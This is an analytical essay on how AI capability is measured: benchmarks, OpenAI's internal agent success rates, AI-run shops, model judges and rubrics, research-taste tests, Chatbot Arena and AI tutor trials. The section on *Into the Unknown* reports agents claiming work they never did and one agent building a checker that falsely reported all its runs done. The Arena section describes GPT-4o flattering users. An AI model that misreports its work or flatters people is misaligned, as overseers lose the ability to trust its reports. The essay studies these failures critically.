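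RLI projects also give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose an agent gets each requirement in a brief right 90% of the time, and one failure is enough to make the work unacceptable. If its failures are independent, it will satisfy a brief with seven requirements 48% of the time, but one with 25 requirements only 7% of the time. The automation rate can therefore rise quickly after a modest improvement. An agent that gets each requirement right 95% of the time would satisfy the longer brief 28% of the time, about four times as often.

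Three evaluators vote on each RLI project, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between them. If that figure comes from the early results, it is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it appears, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Agreement on the projects that came close to passing would be more informative.

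The scores people now quote from the model-graded variant, GDPval-AA, rate models against one another rather than against professionals, using an Elo scale like the one for chess players. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The leading models are evidently very close, but we can't tell from these scores whether they are better or worse than professionals.

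Even the RLI leaves out much of what makes freelance work difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession. A freelancer with an unclear brief can ask the client about it, and finding out what the client wants may be the hardest part of the job.

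### What OpenAI's researchers hand over to agents

Companies that use AI agents have records of tasks that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

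Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models.

An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes how OpenAI judged success. An AI agent classified each task's outcome and whether a person had to step in. Task lengths were estimates of how long the work would take a human, whereas METR timed people. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures come from an updated version of this method.

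Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly distort the success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents clearly succeed at 30 and clearly fail at 35, and the classifier marks the other 35 as uncertain. The reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The uncertain tasks are also likely to be the more open-ended ones, so leaving them out can give records of real work some of the same bias as benchmarks.

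The figures can also change because researchers delegate different tasks. Suppose an agent succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. Its overall success rate would be 36% if a fifth of its tasks were monitoring and the rest were coding, but 52% if the split were even, although the agent hadn't improved. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, whose September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January.

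Delegation can also shift the other way, as people who come to trust agents give them harder work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that the share who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. OpenAI's rates are for tasks of similar length, which removes part of this effect, but some three-hour tasks are much harder than others. OpenAI cautions that the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate a change in ability. It could isolate one by giving the March agents a random sample of October's tasks.

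Agents can be useful even if they succeed less than half the time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. That is consistent with the success rates, because a researcher can run several agents at once and throw away the failures. Somebody still has to find the failures, though, and researchers complained to OpenAI about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

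### Naam's gap

Naam argues from data of this kind that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimates the length of task that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time, and does the same for Google using the model card (the developer's published description) for Gemini 4 Argon. He then compares these time horizons with those that benchmarks imply for the same models. He gets the benchmark figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons, not directly from METR's chart.

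At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam gives a converted horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

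OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on the 12-minute figure. The table's figures come from applying METR's formula to the two success rates for each month. Tasks of two to four hours are counted as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, which are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
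| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October, 16 minutes, is close to Naam's figure. But the table weakens his claim that progress at real work is dramatically slower than the benchmarks suggest. He bases that claim on the 80% horizon, which also hardly changed in the table. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, but not dramatically slower. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they come from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

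Naam records three objections to his argument. The first is that the ECI may be the wrong index to start from. This objection has some force because nobody measured the 26.7 hours directly. METR's own figures make the gap smaller but don't remove it. In early 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes, roughly six times OpenAI's 12 minutes, even though OpenAI's researchers had newer models by the autumn. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is a 50% horizon, it is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. Errors in METR's human times could also narrow the gap. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a consistent error would reduce Naam's 33 to about 14.

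Even if Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data, that wouldn't explain the gap, because Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's models with work inside those same companies. Such a lead would matter to anyone using his figures to estimate how far the industry has automated AI research. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, an internal horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's would put Anthropic about 18 months ahead, and public test scores show the companies much closer together than that.

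Anthropic has published a different measure, reporting that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. This percentage can't be converted into a time horizon, which is why Naam wants Anthropic to release data like OpenAI's.

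The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A benchmark's makers try to remove tasks that nobody could do, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by 33 gives a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours. An agent with that horizon on real work would complete about 80% of the feasible tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI's agents completed 35% of all tasks of that length, feasible or not. Impossible tasks would have to make up 56% of the total to explain the whole difference, which is hard to believe. But if even 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, leaving them out would roughly double the 80% horizon in the table.

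OpenAI's rule about interventions may matter more than any of these objections. Its September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone were less than half of their successes, so they succeeded at more than 70% with or without help. The share that needed help has probably fallen since, so 70% may be too high. How much the rule matters also depends on what the interventions were. If a researcher had to correct a mistake, the agent couldn't have done the task alone. If the researcher added a preference they had forgotten to mention, the agent lacked information that METR's instructions would have included from the start.

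METR and OpenAI may also define human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code and needs much less time, OpenAI will report much shorter time horizons than METR would for agents that can do the same work.

OpenAI's data make it likely that the gap is severalfold, but they don't establish a factor of 33, which depends on the ECI conversion, the 80% standard and the treatment of interventions. Predictions based on METR's chart of when AI will do a month of real work unaided are still probably too early, by a year or more if the gap is roughly as large as Naam thinks.

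### A shop that reportedly lost $62,000

Researchers at OpenAI choose which tasks to delegate and check the results. Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on the office shop, gave an AI agent a whole business to run. In April 2026 the firm opened Andon Market in San Francisco, with the agent, called Luna and running on Anthropic's Claude models, as manager. According to *World's first AI store manager* (Komando.com, 2026), Luna had $100,000 to spend, signed a lease, bargained with suppliers and hired people.

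Huxiu reports that the shop lost $62,000 in four months, fell behind on its rent and approved staff leave carelessly. At that rate, the $100,000 would last about six and a half months.

Profit depends on things that benchmarks leave out. A shop's manager must work out what customers want, deal with employees and suppliers, and sometimes spend weeks dealing with the consequences of a bad order. A loss of this size is therefore evidence against the idea that an agent with excellent benchmark scores can take over a small business.

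But the figure doesn't show how good a manager Luna is, because there is no human baseline. Many new shops lose money in their first four months, and a capable person with the same premises and budget might have lost $20,000 or $80,000. The total also combines one-time costs, such as fitting out the premises, with continuing losses, and it leaves out other things an owner might care about. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* ("AI shop in San Francisco") reports that the employees were satisfied. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If he is right, $62,000 might be a reasonable price for the publicity.

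People also contributed to the result. In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had also forgotten the staff policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

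In a second experiment, Andon Labs has a café in Stockholm whose manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported in May that the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 since mid-April. Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained the loss. They can't be the whole explanation, because the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) adds that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A human manager's wages would also have exceeded the takings from ten purchases, so we can't tell from this whether the problem is a bad manager or a bad location.

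The mistakes are more informative than the financial results. Mona set up the electricity, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory, since Mona forgets an old order once it drops out of the text available to the model. Luna's forgotten staff policy looks like the same weakness in another company's model, and it is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Better record-keeping might fix the orders without bringing in more customers. To find out how much of the losses comes from the AI, Andon Labs would need several similar shops with the same budget, half of them managed by people.

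## Judging research that has no answer key

Andon Labs could count the money its shop lost. A research proposal has no comparable figure, and the experiment it proposes may take a year. Evaluators therefore rely on someone's judgment instead of an answer key, so the score depends on the judge as well as the work.

### Experts, rubrics and model judges

The obvious substitute for an answer key is expert opinion. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on when such opinion deserves trust. The field must have regularities to learn, and the expert must have practiced for a long time with feedback. Research meets these conditions only in part. A chemist soon finds out whether a reaction worked, but someone who chooses research directions may wait years to find out whether a choice was good,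 and almost never learns what the rejected directions would have produced.

A rubric breaks the judgment into a written list of criteria. One criterion might be that every number in the paper matches the experiment's logs. Graders are more likely to agree about that than about whether the paper is good, and readers can see why a paper lost points. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of.

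A model judge is an AI model that grades work, usually with a rubric in its prompt. Model judges are fast and cheap, but *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) lists research showing that they favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and text they wrote themselves. Calibrating them against expert judgments helps. Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company Forum AI builds model judges, adjusted theirs until they reproduced experts' labels of AI answers about news. The adjusted judges then matched the experts far better than an unadjusted leading model did.

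### How much agreement is luck

Without an answer key, the usual evidence that a judge is reliable is its agreement with an expert, and the usual evidence for the expert is agreement with another expert. But raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two experts each sort 100 papers into publishable and unpublishable. Both accept 5 papers, both reject 85, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the papers, yet each rejects half of the papers the other accepts.

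But each of them accepts only 10 papers in 100. Two people who accepted a tenth of the papers at random would both accept 1% and both reject 81%, so they would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining 18 points that the experts gained:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

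A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the experts had each accepted half the papers and still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. The same problem affects the agreement rate reported for the Remote Labor Index.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and handles more than two raters and scales with more than two grades. In Goldfarb and colleagues' study, experts who rated the sources and neutrality of AI news answers reached alphas of 0.69 to 0.83. The experts were experienced and applied the same written standards, but they still disagreed noticeably.

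### Fifteen problems nobody had solved

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 open problems for *Into the Unknown* by asking ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One problem is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a way of choosing measurements that reconstructs test functions faster than existing methods.

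The scientists also said what a follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into draft task descriptions and rubrics, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits. One draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version required the new method to match the older methods' final accuracy on at least four of the five, using no more than half the measurements on each. The scientists did this before seeing any AI-written paper, so they couldn't adjust the criteria to fit their overall impression of one.

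Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition in the rubrics. It had internet access, no time limit and up to five rounds to finish. It handed in a paper with code and logs, which GPT-6 Astra graded four times. An item counted as passed if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

A submission then had to pass three gates. The integrity gate checked that the work was honest, for example by confirming that the reported numbers came from the logs. The completeness gate checked for the required files and records, and the sufficiency gate checked for the results the scientist had asked for. Failing a single item at any gate made the submission invalid.

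None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid.

| Agent | Passed integrity (of 15) | Passed completeness | Passed sufficiency | Met 90% of sufficiency items | Share of all completeness and sufficiency items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 80% |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 44% to 71% |

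The zeros are weaker evidence about the science than they seem. An agent that meets most requirements in a long rubric will still usually miss at least one. Many failures concerned paperwork. In 128 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate (for example, a timestamped plan could be missing), while 83 missed the scientific targets. Strict gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of items, a flawless paper judged on 50 items would pass only 36% of the time. Because all the submissions came from agents, we don't know how many papers by scientists would pass.

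The integrity failures are harder to excuse. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity gate, most often because the paper didn't match its code, its numbers contradicted the evidence, or it claimed work that the agent never did. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments off its schedule. It then built a completion checker from the same schedule, and the checker reported that all 41 runs were done.

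### What the scientists saw and the rubrics missed

To test the rubrics, Lee and colleagues gave the original authors three anonymous AI follow-ups to each paper and asked them three questions. The team then split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric had an item about each one and, if so, whether the model judge had reached the same verdict. The last column of the table shows the rate of coverage multiplied by the rate of agreement.

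| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Rubric had an item | Judge agreed, where it had | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it near the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The rubrics did very well on the conditions the scientists had set in advance. On scientific merit, the rubrics and the judge together caught about half of the scientists' concerns. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another said that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this, and the judge passed both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons but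 thought they didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

Even the perfect score in the first row shows only that the judge rarely misses a failure to reach the goal, not how often it rejects something a scientist would accept. The check starts from faults that the scientists found, so a judge that failed every item would also score 100%.

### How much of a score comes from the judge

Researchers can use tasks with known answers to test judges meant for tasks without them. In *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), agents repeat 16 published analyses of microscope images, such as counting or tracking cells. Each run gets an outcome score, which compares its output with the correct result, and a process score, for which a model uses an expert's rubric to judge the method and quality checks. The model judge passed 27% of the items an expert failed, and failed 7% of the items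 the expert passed.

The effect of these error rates depends on how much of the work is good. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 items, half of which deserve to pass. It passes 465 good ones and 135 bad ones, so 78% of its passes are right, and its kappa with the expert is 0.66. If only 100 deserve to pass, the judge passes 93 good ones and 243 bad ones. Only 28% of its passes are then right, and kappa falls to 0.32, although its error rates are the same. Open research looks more like the second case, because few of the agents' papers are good.

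Pan and colleagues also found that the process score couldn't separate correct runs from wrong ones. The judge's leniency may explain part of this, but even a perfect judge of method might not have fixed it, because an agent can choose a sensible method, check its images and document everything, and still lose track of the cells.

Epstein tried to isolate the judge's contribution with a wargame in which players propose actions and a referee decides how hard each one is by setting a target for the roll of a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed for 378 actions, so only the referee could change the result. Rerunning the same model as referee changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it adjusted a target from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the target freely. Switching between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro added about three points, too small a difference for nine games to confirm.

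A total can hide these changes. A panel of four model referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. The reversals would hardly affect a benchmark average, but they would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to know whether a particular paper was sound.

Epstein hasn't tested whether grading AI research works the same way. *Into the Unknown* has some evidence that it does, and that the choice of model can matter more than it did in the game. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the 52 submissions the same overall grade in all four gradings, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Opus was more consistent on individual items, but its inconsistent grades were more often on items that decided a gate.

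GPT-6 Astra was therefore a reasonable choice of judge, but it also graded its own papers and ranked them first. Since model judges tend to favor their own text, another judge needs to confirm Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5. The scientists can't confirm it, because the papers they read came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This objection doesn't apply to the main finding, because Astra didn't pass any of its own papers either.

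### Choosing between two proposals

The scientists in *Into the Unknown* chose the research directions for the agents. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can make such choices themselves, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In 60% of pairs, the best model picked the proposal that experts had labeled better, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near 50%, the score expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

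With 92 pairs, these results are weak evidence of anything except a gap between models and people. A score of 60% means about 55 correct choices. Someone who guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessers would do so more often. The November scores don't show that models have become worse, either, because guessing could plausibly produce scores as low as about 40%.

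The 77% rate at which people match the expert labels equals their accuracy only if every label is correct, and experts presumably make mistakes too. If the person taking the test and the expert are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 87% of the time, because they match when both are right or both are wrong (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77).

A model that always chose the better proposal would then score only 87%, losing points only where the expert was wrong. Several experts working together on each label would raise this ceiling. Fashions shared across the field would have a worse effect. If most people in the field overrate the same kind of project, their agreement will overstate their accuracy, and a model can score well by learning to overrate those projects too.

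### METR's two judgment tasks

METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues is best known for its time horizons, but it also included tests of judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report gives two results that are hard to reconcile. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

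Both can be true if the standard for the rating is lower than usefulness, since a design could be competent without giving METR any information it wanted. Newsroom America doesn't specify the standard, so the rating supports a claim of improvement over the year but not that models can design evaluations METR would use.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task was probably LMCA, a dataset that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*) built it on the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Nobody can check whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and opponents can often agree that a particular objection to it is serious.

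Questions without an answer key can still have plainly wrong answers. The dataset has 951 critiques of short arguments, which experts rated from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness and strength. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so he ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

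Agreement is weaker on other items, and the standard is largely one person's judgment. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, while the next most active rater did 211. The published ranking scores models by how far their ratings are from hers, so if she were wrong about a critique, a model that saw the mistake would lose points, as it would in *TASTE*.

### Whether progress on such work can be measured

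Without an answer key, a rising score might reflect lenient judges or polished prose rather than better research. Some people conclude from this that nobody can measure progress on hard-to-verify work.

LMCA addresses part of this problem, because Cooper's ratings stayed the same for every model. Random ratings produce an error of 0.173 on its ranking measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo's error was 0.158, barely better, and GPT-5's was 0.080. Lenient judges can't explain that improvement, but a change in style might. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are nearly always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could do well partly by recognizing whether a person or a model wrote each critique. Scoring the models only on critiques by the same kind of author would show how much this matters.

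Todd (2026) goes further in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, arguing that AI is improving quickly almost everywhere and is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks. If the trend on LMCA since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd also describes a test of research taste in which models design experiments to improve another model. Models with better taste reach the same performance with less computing power, so the test gives a measure of taste that anyone can check.

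These examples show that measurement is possible. They are weaker evidence that everything is improving, because Todd can only draw on abilities that somebody has found a way to score, which is the selection bias Naam describes. Newer models showed no improvement on the *TASTE* benchmark.

Some evidence also counts against Todd's view that training on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked. On LMCA in 2025, letting a model reason at length before answering sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, but seldom by much. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code. Newer models may behave differently, but METR (2026) found a similar division in Claude Mythos 5.2. METR called the model a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain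 about this.

Measurement by judgment is possible but expensive and limited in range. Comparing two models on 92 pairs leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if their mistakes are unrelated. Reducing that to five points would take nearly 770 expert-labeled pairs. Once models judge as well as the experts, more labels of the same quality won't show whether the models have improved.

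### Waiting to see what the research leads to

Later outcomes, such as whether other laboratories replicate a finding or whether a proposed method comes into use, could reveal what experts' labels can't. Lee and colleagues cite a case where such a check changed the verdict. Si and colleagues found that research ideas written by language models lost most of their apparent novelty once people carried them out.

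The drawback is delay. Lee and colleagues faced this problem when they selected papers for *Into the Unknown*. For papers published by 2024, they could require that other researchers had cited the work, and the most cited had 428 citations. The 2026 papers had between zero and six citations, which were almost no evidence of their value, so for those papers they relied on the scientists' opinion that the work was worth building on. An evaluator who waited two years to grade GPT-6 Astra's research would learn about a model that hardly anyone still used. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the best models would have grown about a hundredfold in those two years.

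Outcomes need interpretation as well. Replication shows that a result is true but doesn't show whether it was worth having. Adoption depends partly on who published the work and how hard they promoted it. Rejected proposals usually have no outcome at all, so outcomes wouldn't reveal that a judge was turning down every brilliant but odd idea.

Delayed outcomes are more useful for testing judges than for testing the latest models. Old projects could provide outcomes immediately, but a model may have been trained on their results, so the evaluator would need unpublished projects, such as a laboratory's archive of successes and failures. Without such an archive, a funder could have a model judge score several hundred proposals now, fund a random sample of the low-scoring ones along with the high-scoring ones, and compare the scores with the results in 2028. If the high-scoring projects did no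 better than the low-scoring ones, the judge's scores for newer research would deserve little weight, even if they closely matched experts' scores.

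## Measuring effects on people: preference votes, field trials and community standards

An AI tutor could solve every problem in a textbook and still teach its students nothing. Students use a tutor so that they can later do the work alone, and much of the value of an adviser or a colleague also depends on what other people go on to do. Testing the model by itself does not measure these effects. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. Students whose version gave guidance instead of answers avoided this harm. Both groups used GPT-4, so testing its mathematical ability could not have predicted the difference.

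### From votes to ratings

The cheapest way to bring people into a measurement is to ask which of two answers they like better. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, a visitor types any request, gets replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site needs no answer key, and visitors keep supplying new questions. Simply ranking models by win rate would be unfair, though, because some meet stronger opponents than others. The operators use the Bradley-Terry formula instead, which gives each model a rating, R:

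P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the same kind of curve as in Epoch AI's capability index, with a rival model in place of a benchmark.

Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against model B. The formula turns that into a lead of 100 points. If B beats C by the same margin and has a rating of 1,100, then A has 1,200 and C has 1,000. The formula then predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if no visitor ever compared them. A fourth model, D, is compared only with C and wins 70% of the votes. The formula puts D 147 points above C, at 1,147, which is below A even though D has a higher win rate.

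The prediction about A and C holds only if one number is enough to describe each model. If programmers prefer A and people who want poems prefer C, the ratings depend on how many people from each group visited the site.

### What the votes reward

Visitors vote soon after reading. They can tell whether an answer is clear, and sometimes whether code runs, but seldom whether medical advice is right. They also tend to prefer long answers with plenty of formatting. In 2024 the operators introduced "style control", which adds terms to the rating formula for an answer's length and for features such as headings and lists. If voters' preference for long answers accounts for 40 points of a model's 100-point lead, its adjusted lead is 60. The operators later made the adjusted ranking the default. The correction can go too far, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. It also works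 only for features that a program can count.

Flattery is much harder to count. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people complained that the model praised nearly everything they wrote. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. This happened outside the Arena, but Arena voters have the same tastes and spend even less time with a model, so they are less likely to tire of its praise.

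*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users" on typical requests, not performance in long tasks with real consequences. That conclusion seems too harsh for requests where the voter can check the result, but about right for advice.

### Twenty-seven private entries

Developers can also influence the rankings through what they submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million votes on 243 models and found that the Arena let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

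Choosing the best of many scores raises a rating even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a rating with a random error whose standard deviation is about 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of votes, but that lead can move it up several places when the leading models are as close as they are on GDPval-AA.

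Companies also get data from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of questions like the Arena's. Practice on one kind of question therefore helped a lot, but the experiment doesn't show how much any company gained on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues also found that the operators had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, which weakens the chains of shared opponents that the formula relies on.

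Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The company began the investigation after noticing that visitors rarely saw its model. The operators had published a policy in December 2024 promising consistent sampling, but Singh and colleagues continued to see disparities. They asked the operators to publish every score, cap the number of private variants, and treat open and closed models alike when choosing which to show and which to retire.

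The operators disputed parts of the analysis, replying that any developer may submit more variants and that private testing helps companies find the version people prefer. This is a fair defense of testing variants, but not of publishing a lucky score. Collecting new votes on the chosen variant after its release would remove the luck and keep the benefit to users. The defense also holds only if the public gets the variant that earned the score. Meta had reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. The operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they tightened their rules.

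### Three trials of AI tutors

A vote records what someone thinks of an answer just after reading it. Researchers can measure what an AI system does for people over weeks or months by giving it to a randomly chosen group of participants and comparing them with the rest. They usually report the difference in standard deviations (SD), so that results from tests with different scales can be compared. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

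Three such trials of AI tutors came out in 2026. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini*, half of 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone used Gemini for eight weeks. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly chosen grades in each school practiced on the learning website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose half of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI study assistant to their courses for a semester.

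| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Middle schoolers in remedial mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates in many subjects |
| Place of the AI | Pairs of students used it in lessons planned by their teacher | One click away during practice | Optional, on the course website |
| Use | About 15 hours on average | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever opened it |
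| Outcome | Test by an outside firm | School district's standard test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per year | −0.37 SD |

The Maryland figure is the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that a tool hardly anyone used should have had almost no effect. If it affected only the 15% of students who opened it, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 SD, enough to put an average student below 99% of the class. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD, which on the same assumption would mean a drop of six SD among the users.

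Differences between the instructors are a more likely explanation. An instructor who sets fewer online quizzes lowers recorded participation for the whole class, and a strict grader lowers everyone's grades. With only 15 instructors on each side, chance can put more of the strict ones in one group. If instructors' average grades vary by 0.4 SD, a gap of 0.29 SD between the groups would be only about two standard errors. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by matching instructors who taught the same or similar courses. But their estimate for all courses, a fall of 0.29 SD, was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The −0.37 estimate comes from the smaller set of exactly matched courses.

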